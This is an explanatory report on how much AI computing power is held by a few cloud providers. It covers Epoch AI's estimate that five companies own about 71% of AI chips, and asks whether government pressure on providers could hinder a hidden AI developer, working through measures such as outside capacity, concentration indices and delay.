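# How much AI computing power runs through a few providers, and whether pressure on them can last

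## How AI developers obtain computing power and why providers are a point of pressure

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers need it to create a model, and they need more every time someone uses the model. It comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in large data centres. Most of the leading developers rent their chips from other companies, known as compute providers. These providers interest people who study how governments might restrain dangerous AI development, because a government that cannot find or punish a developer may still be able to put pressure on the company that rents chips to that developer.

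### Chips and operations

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models. This arithmetic consists of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can happen at the same time. CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term for chips that are made faster and more efficient at AI calculations by making them slower and less efficient at others. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own, called the TPU, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. AI chips are also called accelerators.

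The unit of work is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. A chip has a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while a training run has a total, in plain FLOP. The two are as different as kilometres per hour and kilometres, and writers mix them up fairly often. They are related by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

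Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from a chip research firm. If a developer ran ten thousand of them for thirty days at 40% of peak speed, a round figure chosen for illustration, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five thousand chips would take sixty days to do the same work. Losing half its chips may therefore delay a developer without stopping it, which matters for any plan to cut off a developer's access to computing power.

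The "8-bit" in that figure is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes the numbers less precise and the arithmetic faster. As a rough rule, halving the digits doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about half its 8-bit speed. Developers have found that models work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

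### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for good values for them. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model makes predictions about a huge body of text or other data, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The result is a general model that is not specialized for any particular task. A large pretraining run normally requires thousands of chips for weeks or months, and they must be wired closely together because they constantly exchange results.

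Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose, such as polite conversation, legal drafting, or a use that a government wants to prevent. It can take a small fraction of the compute that pretraining took.

Inference means running the finished model to answer users or carry out the steps of an automated task. Each answer costs little, but the total cost keeps growing as long as people use the model. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many suppliers, because copies of a model in different cities can answer different users without exchanging data.

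An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. A developer who starts from such a model skips pretraining and needs compute only for fine-tuning and inference. A provider that refuses to supply compute for pretraining therefore blocks developers who train from scratch, but not those who start from a downloaded model.

### Counting different chips in one unit

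Because there are dozens of AI chip models, their computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds. Epoch uses 8-bit speeds because the format is now widespread in inference and, as far as it can tell, in training at the major companies. The H100 serves as the unit because people can understand a quantity of familiar chips more easily than a number with eighteen zeros.

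Epoch itself calls the unit an "imperfect proxy", since it rests on specifications on paper. Memory is the clearest omission. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory. In a single conversation this reading tends to take longer than the arithmetic does. Take a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, enough for at most 48 full readings a second, and so about 48 tokens. The H200, a later version of the same chip, delivers 4.8 terabytes per second according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which allows about 69. In its sales estimates Epoch AI groups the two chips together because their specifications are similar, memory being the main difference. By peak speed they count for about the same, and yet one of them can write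 over 40% faster in this case. (The gap changes when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can then serve all of them.)

The choice of 8 bits also matters. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's newer B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. By the halving rule, the B200 should manage about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, or about 2.3 H100e. A developer who can use 4 bits gets about 4.5 times the H100's top speed from a B200. It is less clear whether developers can do this in training. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, thought that some might start using these low-precision features in 2026, but had no evidence at the time of writing that any had done so at scale.

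Epoch AI has since built an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Its *AI chips* page reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The way chips are arranged also affects how much inference they can do. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2025 Nvidia design in which one set of chips handles the memory-heavy phase of inference and another handles the arithmetic-heavy phase. This lets the operator get more out of the hardware without changing its peak speed on paper.

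H100e remains a reasonable unit for large training runs, where arithmetic dominates, but it is less reliable for inference. For the problem of a hidden developer, its biggest flaw is probably that it leaves out location. Ten thousand H100e count the same whether they are in one building or spread over two hundred small owners, but they are only much use for a large pretraining run if they are in one building.

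### Buying, renting, or having a rich parent

A developer can avoid depending on a provider by buying its own chips, but it must first find the money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for about $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. Ten thousand chips at that price cost $250 million, not including servers, cabling or a building. A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre as a whole draws roughly twice what its chips do, so ten thousand chips need about 20 megawatts. A developer that owns a cluster of that size can no longer stay hidden, because it has a building, a grid connection and suppliers who know where it is. Few developers have bought their own chips on this scale. Before SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned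 most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates of who holds the world's AI chips.

AI developers usually rent computing power from a provider, which buys the chips and runs the data centre. Some providers are hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle. Unlike the others, Meta has no cloud division and keeps its chips for its own use. Other providers are neoclouds, younger and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, other well-known ones include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI counts at least dozens more. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

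Other developers are part of larger companies and use the parent's chips. Google DeepMind, for example, shares Google's chips with the company's other products and with outside cloud customers, so it can't use all of them. Because the provider and the developer are the same company, a threat to the provider also threatens the developer.

In practice, companies combine these arrangements. Meta owns many chips but has also signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents machines from neoclouds and provides them to its own customers, so the company a customer signs with may not own the chips. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

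A developer in hiding has fewer options because it has no rich parent company and a bulk purchase would expose it. If it needs thousands of chips, the natural route is to rent them, perhaps through a front company. A developer that needs only eight can buy them for about $200,000 in total, at Huang's average price, and run them in a single server without using a provider.

### Why press the provider

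Punishment works when the authorities can find the target and the target has something to lose. A developer with no fixed address may meet neither condition. For example, a group's members might live in several countries under false names and keep their model on rented machines. The authorities would have nobody to serve with a court order, and if one provider closed the account, the group could copy its files to another. A provider is easier to find and has more to lose. Its data centres cannot move, and it has bank accounts, operating licences and many other customers who would leave if it got into serious trouble. It also continually needs new chips from a few designers. Facilitator pressure is the use of law, sanctions or threats against such a company to stop or deter the developer it serves.

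Governments have long used private companies in this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks must keep records, verify customers and act against illicit flows of money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which makes the fullest case for regulating AI through compute providers, cites both examples and proposes similar duties for these providers. They would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut them off.

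The provider's side of the bargain is easy to write down. Let *m* be the profit from a suspect customer, *L* the loss if the government punishes the provider for serving it, and *p* the chance that this happens. A provider that cares only about money will refuse the customer when

*p* × *L* > *m*

If a customer brings in $5 million of profit and the penalty for serving it would be $1 billion, a chance of just over half a percent of being penalized is enough to give the provider a financial reason to refuse the customer. The approach is attractive mainly because the government does not need to catch the developer, or even be very likely to catch the provider, as long as the penalty is far larger than the profit from one customer.

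By the same inequality, pressure will be weak on a neocloud that depends on a few large customers, because its *m* is high. It will also be weak on a company that has no assets, suppliers or customers within the government's reach, or that is protected by its own government, because its *L* is low. A provider that does not know who its customers are cannot refuse them because of who they are, however much it fears punishment. Requiring identity checks helps, because it makes not knowing an offence, but a competent front company may pass them.

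Heim and colleagues do not make the case for pressure on hidden developers. Their scheme complements ordinary regulation of AI companies, most of which have offices and lawyers. It focuses on the most advanced systems, and they expect it to affect only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They say its success depends on adoption by many countries, because otherwise AI work may migrate to places with looser oversight. The provider matters more when the developer is hidden, because it may be the only party within reach. But a hidden developer also has strong reason to find a supplier beyond the reach of hostile governments, and to keep its compute use below the level that anyone monitors.

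A few large companies own much of the world's AI compute, so pressure on them may well be a promising way to influence a developer who needs a hundred thousand chips in one place. That concentration could be almost irrelevant for a developer who needs only a hundred, because a small supplier elsewhere can fill the order. The effect of pressure on this smaller developer depends on how much of the compute it needs must pass through companies that a government can press.

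## What leverage over compute providers means and how to measure it

Leverage over compute providers is how much their refusal to rent would hinder a developer's project, by stopping it, delaying it or raising its cost. Measuring it means comparing how the project goes if every provider is willing to rent to the developer with how it goes if the providers under pressure refuse and the developer has to rent from the others. If the project finishes on the same day at the same price either way, the pressure gives no leverage, even if the companies that refused own most of the world's AI chips.

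A government therefore has leverage only over a particular project, through a particular group of providers, by a particular date. This makes leverage hard to look up. Published figures on market share, market concentration and the chip supply chain have some bearing on it, but each can be high when leverage is low.

### Market share

The best-known figures are shares of spending on cloud infrastructure, which is computing that companies rent over the internet. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% for the third quarter of 2025, and 63% combined (the rounded shares add up to 62%). *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses newer data from the same firm, gives 26%, 19% and 16% for a year later.

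These are shares of all cloud spending, most of which has little to do with AI. AI-specific services made up only about a third of the market in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A company's share of AI services could be quite different from its share of the whole market. The large providers don't publish the split between AI and other services, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), so outsiders have a hard time calculating it.

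Revenue is also a poor guide to who holds the chips. Carpinelli and colleagues describe Meta's data centres as comparable in extent to those of the three market leaders, but Meta mainly runs its own applications on them and doesn't appear in Haranas' ranking. Anthropic appears with 2% of the market, although it rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google. When a customer pays Anthropic to use a model, the sale counts as Anthropic's revenue, though the chips may well belong to Amazon. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership are better suited to studying leverage.

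Better data would not solve the whole problem, because a small share of a huge market can be a lot of computing power. Cloud spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a provider with 0.1% of the market would have taken in $168 million that quarter. That provider would not appear on a list of market leaders, but it might easily serve a developer with a $5 million budget.

### Concentration

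Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four companies of equal size score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, with values as of July 2026. For cloud infrastructure the paper gives a top-three share of 63% and an index of 1,410. Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2025 produce exactly that figure:

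29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

The market is about as concentrated as one with seven equal companies. Its index is below 1,800, the level above which US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated. The sum includes only the three leaders, following Akimitsu's rule of not squaring the shares of companies that a source reports only as a group. The index is therefore a lower bound, but probably a close one, because no other company had more than about 4% of the market, so the rest could add roughly 150 points at most. The same sum with the 2026 shares gives 1,293.

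Squaring market shares makes sense if the worry is that a dominant company will raise prices. It causes problems when measuring leverage, because it gives small suppliers almost no weight. CoreWeave's 2% of the market adds four points to the index, and a provider with 0.1% adds a hundredth of a point. Nine neoclouds were among the top 40 cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Most of them could disappear without noticeably changing the index, yet a developer may turn to them after the large companies refuse.

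The index also doesn't show who would refuse. Seven equal providers under one government score the same as seven equal providers under seven hostile governments, although a single government might be able to cut off access to all seven in the first market and only one in the second. Akimitsu, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, warns that concentration is not a reliable measure even of market power, which is what antitrust agencies use it to assess.

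*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a different index with the same name, which could cause further confusion. In this index, a company's "share" is its share of the recorded business relationships in the AI industry. The researchers ran monthly web searches on 36 model developers and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. For computing power and hardware, the index is 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the usual scale, which corresponds to 18.4 companies with equal shares. For the whole network, it is 0.020.

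The figures of 540 for AI hardware and 1,410 for cloud services don't show that hardware is less concentrated, because Cen and colleagues count a relationship once for each month in which it appears, whatever its size. Google's $10 billion cloud contract with Meta counts the same in a given month as a small supplier's first sale. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration. Their map is more useful for tracing who depends on whom, including which chip suppliers a provider could not do without.

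### Control of the chip supply chain

Chipmaking is much more concentrated than chip rental. Akimitsu reports that a single firm, presumably Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. This is an analyst estimate, and the paper doesn't calculate a concentration index from it, but an index that sums squared market shares would be at least 86², or 7,396. Further up the chain, TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that combines logic and memory into a working accelerator, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

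A government with influence over these companies can decide who gets next year's chips. It has much less control over chips already in data centres, which keep working after the manufacturer stops selling to their owner. A cloud provider can close a customer's account the same day, but a chipmaker typically does not know about that customer because it sold the chips to the provider.

Control of the supply chain can still produce leverage indirectly. A provider that would ignore a foreign court order might reconsider if it risked losing its next shipment of chips. Export controls can also limit the growth of providers beyond a government's reach. Both effects work through the stock of chips held by companies that would not refuse government demands, so that stock is the better measure of leverage.

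### Measures that fit the question

Outside capacity is all the AI chips held by anyone who would not join the refusal. Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centres rather than on the buildings. That focus makes sense here too, because companies decide whether to refuse a customer. The developer's requirement is the computing power the project needs at one time, for its planned duration. If the ratio of outside capacity to the requirement is below one, the project cannot run as planned.

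A ratio above one does not guarantee that it can, because the outside chips might be scattered among hundreds of owners, none of whom has enough. To account for this, the supplier count includes only outside suppliers that could fill the whole order alone. This count matters most for a large pretraining run. The ratio may be more informative for inference, which is easier to spread out.

A hypothetical example shows how these measures differ from market share. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity. Three large providers hold 30 units each, and all of them refuse a certain developer. Providers outside this group hold the other 10 units, with two holding 4 units each and twenty holding 0.1 each.

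| Units the developer needs | Share held by the refusing providers | Outside capacity ÷ requirement | Outside suppliers that could each fill the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100 | 22 |

The 50-unit project could not find enough capacity outside, since all the outsiders together have only a fifth of what it needs. The 5-unit project could, but its developer would have to split the work between the two larger outsiders or run it more slowly on one of them. A developer who needs 0.5 units can take the whole order to either of those two companies, and one who needs 0.1 units has 22 possible suppliers.

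The refusing providers hold 90% throughout, and the HHI stays at about 2,732, well above the threshold for high concentration. The twenty small owners contribute 0.2 points to the HHI, although they make up almost all of the suppliers counted for the smallest project.

The example also suggests whom a government should try to recruit next. If the two 4-unit companies joined the refusal, outside capacity would fall to 2 units. No single supplier could then meet the needs of the 0.5-unit project, which would have to combine five small ones, but the 0.1-unit project could still choose from twenty. Recruiting the two mid-sized companies would therefore hinder developers of larger projects considerably but have almost no effect on developers of smaller ones.

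### Denial, delay and added cost

A refusal can have three effects, listed here from strongest to weakest. Denial means the developer can't complete the project by any date that still matters. Delay means the developer finishes late, but while the project still matters. Added cost means the developer finishes on time but pays more.

There is no sharp line between denial and delay, because a developer can often make do with fewer chips by running them for longer. If a run needs *R* units for *T* days and the developer can get only *A* units, it takes about *T* × *R* / *A* days, provided the chips work equally well in the smaller cluster. On one outsider's 4 units, a 90-day run that needs 5 units would take about 113 days, and a 90-day run that needs 50 units would take 1,125 days, or more than three years. The model from the longer run would probably be out of date before it was finished,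 so for most purposes the refusal has stopped the project. A shorter delay can also be valuable if the authorities use the time to find the developer.

The effect of a higher price depends on how much of the budget goes on computing power. Akimitsu gives the standard rule that, for a small price rise, total cost goes up by the percentage increase in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of the total. The metal gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large increase in its price hardly matters, though running out of it could halt production. Computing power, by contrast, is one of the largest costs of AI companies, along with recruiting skilled staff, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. If it made up 60% of a project's budget and the outside supplier charged 50% more, the project would cost 30% more, assuming the developer bought the same amount. A well-funded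 group would pay this, but a poor one might have to shrink its plans.

Threats can raise the price of computing power even when they don't make a provider refuse a contract. If an outside provider expects to earn $2 million from a contract but faces an expected penalty (the chance of punishment times the loss) of $5 million, it can ask the customer for at least $3 million more. The customer may pay, in which case the pressure makes the project more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

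### When a large provider keeps serving, or nobody has room

Suppose one of the three 30-unit providers keeps the customer, perhaps because its own government protects it. A large Chinese provider would be an obvious candidate if Washington were applying the pressure. The companies that refuse still hold 60% of the world's capacity, but the capacity available elsewhere has quadrupled to 40 units. The refusal barely affects the 5-unit project, because one supplier can now take the entire order. Even the 50-unit project can run on that provider's 30 units, in 150 days instead of 90.

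The definition covers this case without a special rule, because any provider that would keep serving the developer counts as outside capacity, however large or respectable it is. The case shows why Heim and colleagues emphasize international adoption so strongly. One large holdout can offset most of what the other companies withhold. But the 5-unit developer now depends on a single supplier, so the leverage returns at once if a government can win that company over.

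Conversely, outside capacity may exist but already be in use by other customers. Carpinelli and colleagues report high utilisation in existing data centres and describe large contracts in which customers commit to a minimum annual spend and may get dedicated capacity. Suppose customers have booked 95% of every provider's chips in the 100-unit world. The two larger outsiders then have 0.2 units free each. Before the refusal, a developer who needed 0.5 units could have gone to any of the three large providers, each with 1.5 units free. After it, no remaining supplier has enough, and the work would take two and a half times as long on the 0.2 units that either of the larger outsiders could offer. The refusal now has real leverage over this project, which it hardly affected when the outsiders had idle machines.

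By contrast, existing bookings reduce the short-run effect of a refusal on the 50-unit project. Only 5 units were free worldwide before anyone refused, so the project could not have started anyway. The refusal may matter more later, since a customer of that size would probably order capacity that providers have yet to build, and the three large companies are the most likely to build it.

Bookings expire, and a provider can sometimes displace one customer for another who pays more. Many providers also rent chips by the hour with no long commitment, which helps small developers most. An estimate of leverage therefore needs both the number of chips that outside providers hold, which is the most the developer could get from them today, and the number they have free, which it could get without outbidding anyone.

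## The share of AI chips owned by the largest cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns the most, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly a quarter of the world total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

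If all five refused to serve a developer, 29% of the world's AI compute would remain. The total was around 20 million H100e, so that would be about 5.8 million, hundreds of times what a ten-thousand-chip project needs.

The 71% is a revised figure. Earlier in 2026, Epoch put the share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The revision, which Epoch doesn't explain, raised both the starting and ending shares by a few percentage points, but in either version the five companies gained seven or eight points in two years.

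### How Epoch AI works out who owns the chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, and the big buyers rarely disclose what they have bought. Epoch AI therefore starts by estimating roughly how many chips each chip company sold, dividing its revenue by the average price of its chips. For example, AMD reported $390 million in 2025 sales of the MI308X, a chip it makes for the Chinese market. At an average price of $12,000, that comes to about 32,500 chips.

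Some chips have an obvious owner, so Epoch assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies. For AMD it relies mostly on one research firm, Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch doubts that Meta and Microsoft together bought 80%, so it treats these shares as high-end estimates.

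Nvidia's chips are the hardest to attribute to owners, because Nvidia makes most of the world's AI compute and sells to many customers. Epoch relies on what Nvidia tells investors. In several quarters of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia said that cloud providers, or large cloud providers, brought in about 45% to 50% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta has no cloud business, so its purchases are counted separately and raise the five companies' share to around 60%. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia instead reported that its top five customers of this kind accounted for slightly over 50%. Epoch sees this as a drop, although the reported share looks flat if the change of category is overlooked.

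Nvidia often sells chips to server manufacturers, which build them into machines for other customers. Three direct buyers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*, but a direct buyer may be a server manufacturer rather than the company that uses the machines. Epoch assumes that Nvidia traces sales through to the final owner in its statements about cloud companies. This seems right, because Nvidia publishes such tracing elsewhere. It estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

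Nvidia doesn't say how much each cloud company buys, so Epoch AI estimates their shares from analysts' figures. Bloomberg analysts attribute 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. Omdia's counts of chips bought in 2024 give a similar ranking, with 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta. Epoch scales the revenue shares up because data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and cloud companies presumably don't buy gaming cards in bulk. Microsoft's 19% of all revenue becomes roughly 21% of data-centre revenue.

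These splits were already becoming outdated by the end of 2025, so Epoch checks them against capital spending, which the companies do disclose. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seems unlikely when Meta was rapidly building AI infrastructure. Epoch instead uses a share of about 13%, which implies that the fraction rose modestly.

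Epoch estimates Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales in a similar way. Oracle's capital spending was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, half of Meta's $72 billion, which would suggest a share of about 6%. Epoch raises this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and so spends most of its capital budget on equipment. That share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle's largest data-centre project that year, had about 250,000 H100e in place. This is about half of the estimated purchases, which is plausible for the company's largest site.

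Epoch estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for most of 2025, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. For the quarter to January 2026, it reduces every share so that the five companies add up to 53%. Epoch describes the exercise as one of "reconciliation". It chose individual shares that fit the known totals, but other shares would fit them too. For instance, it gives Amazon and Google equal shares largely because it has little evidence to tell them apart. The combined share of the five is therefore more reliable than any single company's.

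### The discount for large buyers

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because large customers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers about 5–10% cheaper than neoclouds do. Epoch AI corrects for this with a short piece of algebra. Let *P* be the full price, *d* the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market. Hyperscalers pay *P*(1 − *d*) per chip and everyone else pays *P*, so the average price is

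*h* × *P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*) × *P* = *P*(1 − *hd*)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by the average price gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler paid less than the average. The correction is the average price divided by the price it actually paid:

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 5% discount, the ratio of the average price to their price is 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.03. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Hyperscalers therefore get about 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than they would at the average price. This correction is smaller than the discount because hyperscalers are half the market, so their lower prices also reduce the average. With 50% of the spending, they would get about 51–53% of the chips, so even a large error in the assumed discount would change the estimate only slightly.

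### How far off the 71% could be

Epoch accounts for uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws each input, such as Nvidia's total sales or Meta's share of them, at random from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Epoch uses the median result as its headline figure and the range of the middle 90% of results as its confidence interval. For Google's TPUs, the headline figure is almost 4 million H100e, and the interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

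Epoch AI points out that the intervals for two companies' chip counts can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company has more. Part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If Nvidia sold more than estimated, both companies have more chips than estimated, and their order stays the same.

Epoch gives no interval for the 71%, but here too an error in the total number of Nvidia chips partly cancels out, because it changes the five companies' holdings and everyone else's in the same direction. Errors in the TPU count matter a little more. If the TPUs came to 3.1 million H100e instead of almost 4 million, the five companies' share would be about 70%, and at 4.5 million it would be about 72%. The estimate is weakest on how Nvidia's chips are divided among customers. Nvidia chips make up more than half of the world's AI compute but less than 80%, since TPUs alone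 make up about a fifth. An error of five points in the five companies' share of Nvidia chips would therefore change their share of the world total by 2.5 to 4 points. The true share could well be 67% or 75%, but only a much larger error would bring it down to 50%.

Epoch AI also excludes the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design, on the grounds that the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands. Including these chips would raise the five companies' share slightly. The estimate also omits hardware that Nvidia has made but not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

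Ownership is sometimes unclear. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the xAI data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Epoch assigns chips informally to the company that seems to control them, and warns readers not to use the figures as a guide to anyone's financial assets. Counting chips by control suits the study of leverage, although a chip assigned to a hyperscaler may sit in a building owned by another company, which a government could also pressure.

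*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, examines ownership by counting data centres one by one. It covers about 500 large AI systems, mostly using public reports. In that dataset, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. This is consistent with a few rich companies buying most of the chips, but it is a weak check on the 71%. The 80% includes every company, not just the largest five, and the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It also omits data centres that nobody has written about, which may belong disproportionately to smaller or more secretive owners.

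### Chips sold and chips running

The 20 million H100e are chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, many of which were not yet running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. Someone then has to assemble, ship and install the server and connect it to power. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it had some chips running within weeks of getting access to a finished building.

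Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power is running by assuming a fixed delay between a chip's sale and its first use. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100 equivalents. If the delay is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

A three-month delay removes a fifth of the world's AI compute because the world's stock is growing so fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, which at a steady pace means growing by a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.32, each quarter. Dividing 20 million by 1.32 gives about 15 million, and dividing by 1.32 again gives about 11.5 million, close to Epoch's two figures.

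If the five companies install their chips about as fast as everyone else does, they also own 71% of the chips now running, and other owners have between 3.5 million and 4.6 million H100e in operation. That range, rather than the full 5.8 million, is the relevant figure for a developer who needs machines today. The remaining chips are delayed and not yet running, so a refusal that depends on their absence would lose that advantage within months.

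If the world's stock of AI chips tripled to 20 million H100e over 2025, it was a little under 7 million at the end of 2024. The companies outside the five then held roughly 2 to 2.5 million, assuming their share was between the 37% of early 2024 and the 29% of late 2025. A year later they held 5.8 million. The number of H100e available from them more than doubled in that year, although their share of the total fell over the two years. A developer with a project of fixed size therefore had more places to get computing power, even as the market became more concentrated.

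### Has the share stopped rising?

Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips end in December 2025, and no newer edition seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates who uses the chips and also ends in December 2025. The best evidence for 2026 comes from Nvidia's quarterly results, which point towards a fall in the largest cloud companies' share, though less clearly than Nvidia's executives have suggested.

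In its results for the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers had led its growth. In May it began regularly reporting its data-centre revenue in two categories. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other covers AI clouds, industrial customers and enterprises. In August Nvidia moved one company into Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and recalculated the earlier quarters to match. The percentages below are calculated from the dollar figures in the two versions, with the November results added.

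| Quarter ending | Hyperscale share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, May 2026 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | – | 55% |
| October 2026 | – | 56% |

A single company changed the January 2026 figure by more than 13 points. It also changed which group added more spending in that quarter. In the May version, other customers added $7.6 billion and hyperscalers $3.5 billion. In the August version, hyperscalers added $7.1 billion and other customers $4.0 billion, although other customers' spending still grew faster in percentage terms, by 25% against 20%.

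Nvidia has not named the company. Gene Munster, an investment analyst quoted by Benzinga (2026), links the change to SpaceX, which owns xAI and has begun renting some of its data centres to other developers. This is plausible but far from certain, because Munster estimates that SpaceX accounted for roughly 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, while the recalculation implies that the company that moved accounted for about 6%, or $5.2 billion. If Munster is right, the May version is the better guide to the five companies in Epoch's estimate, because SpaceX is not one of them.

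The two versions also provide a check on Epoch's method, which Epoch wrote down in April 2026, before Nvidia published either. Over the four quarters to January 2026, Hyperscale made up 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the May version and 64% in the August version. Epoch had put the five companies at "over 55%" for about the same period. The agreement is limited evidence for the method because Nvidia's category may not match Epoch's five companies exactly, but a large error could easily have shown up in the new figures, and none did.

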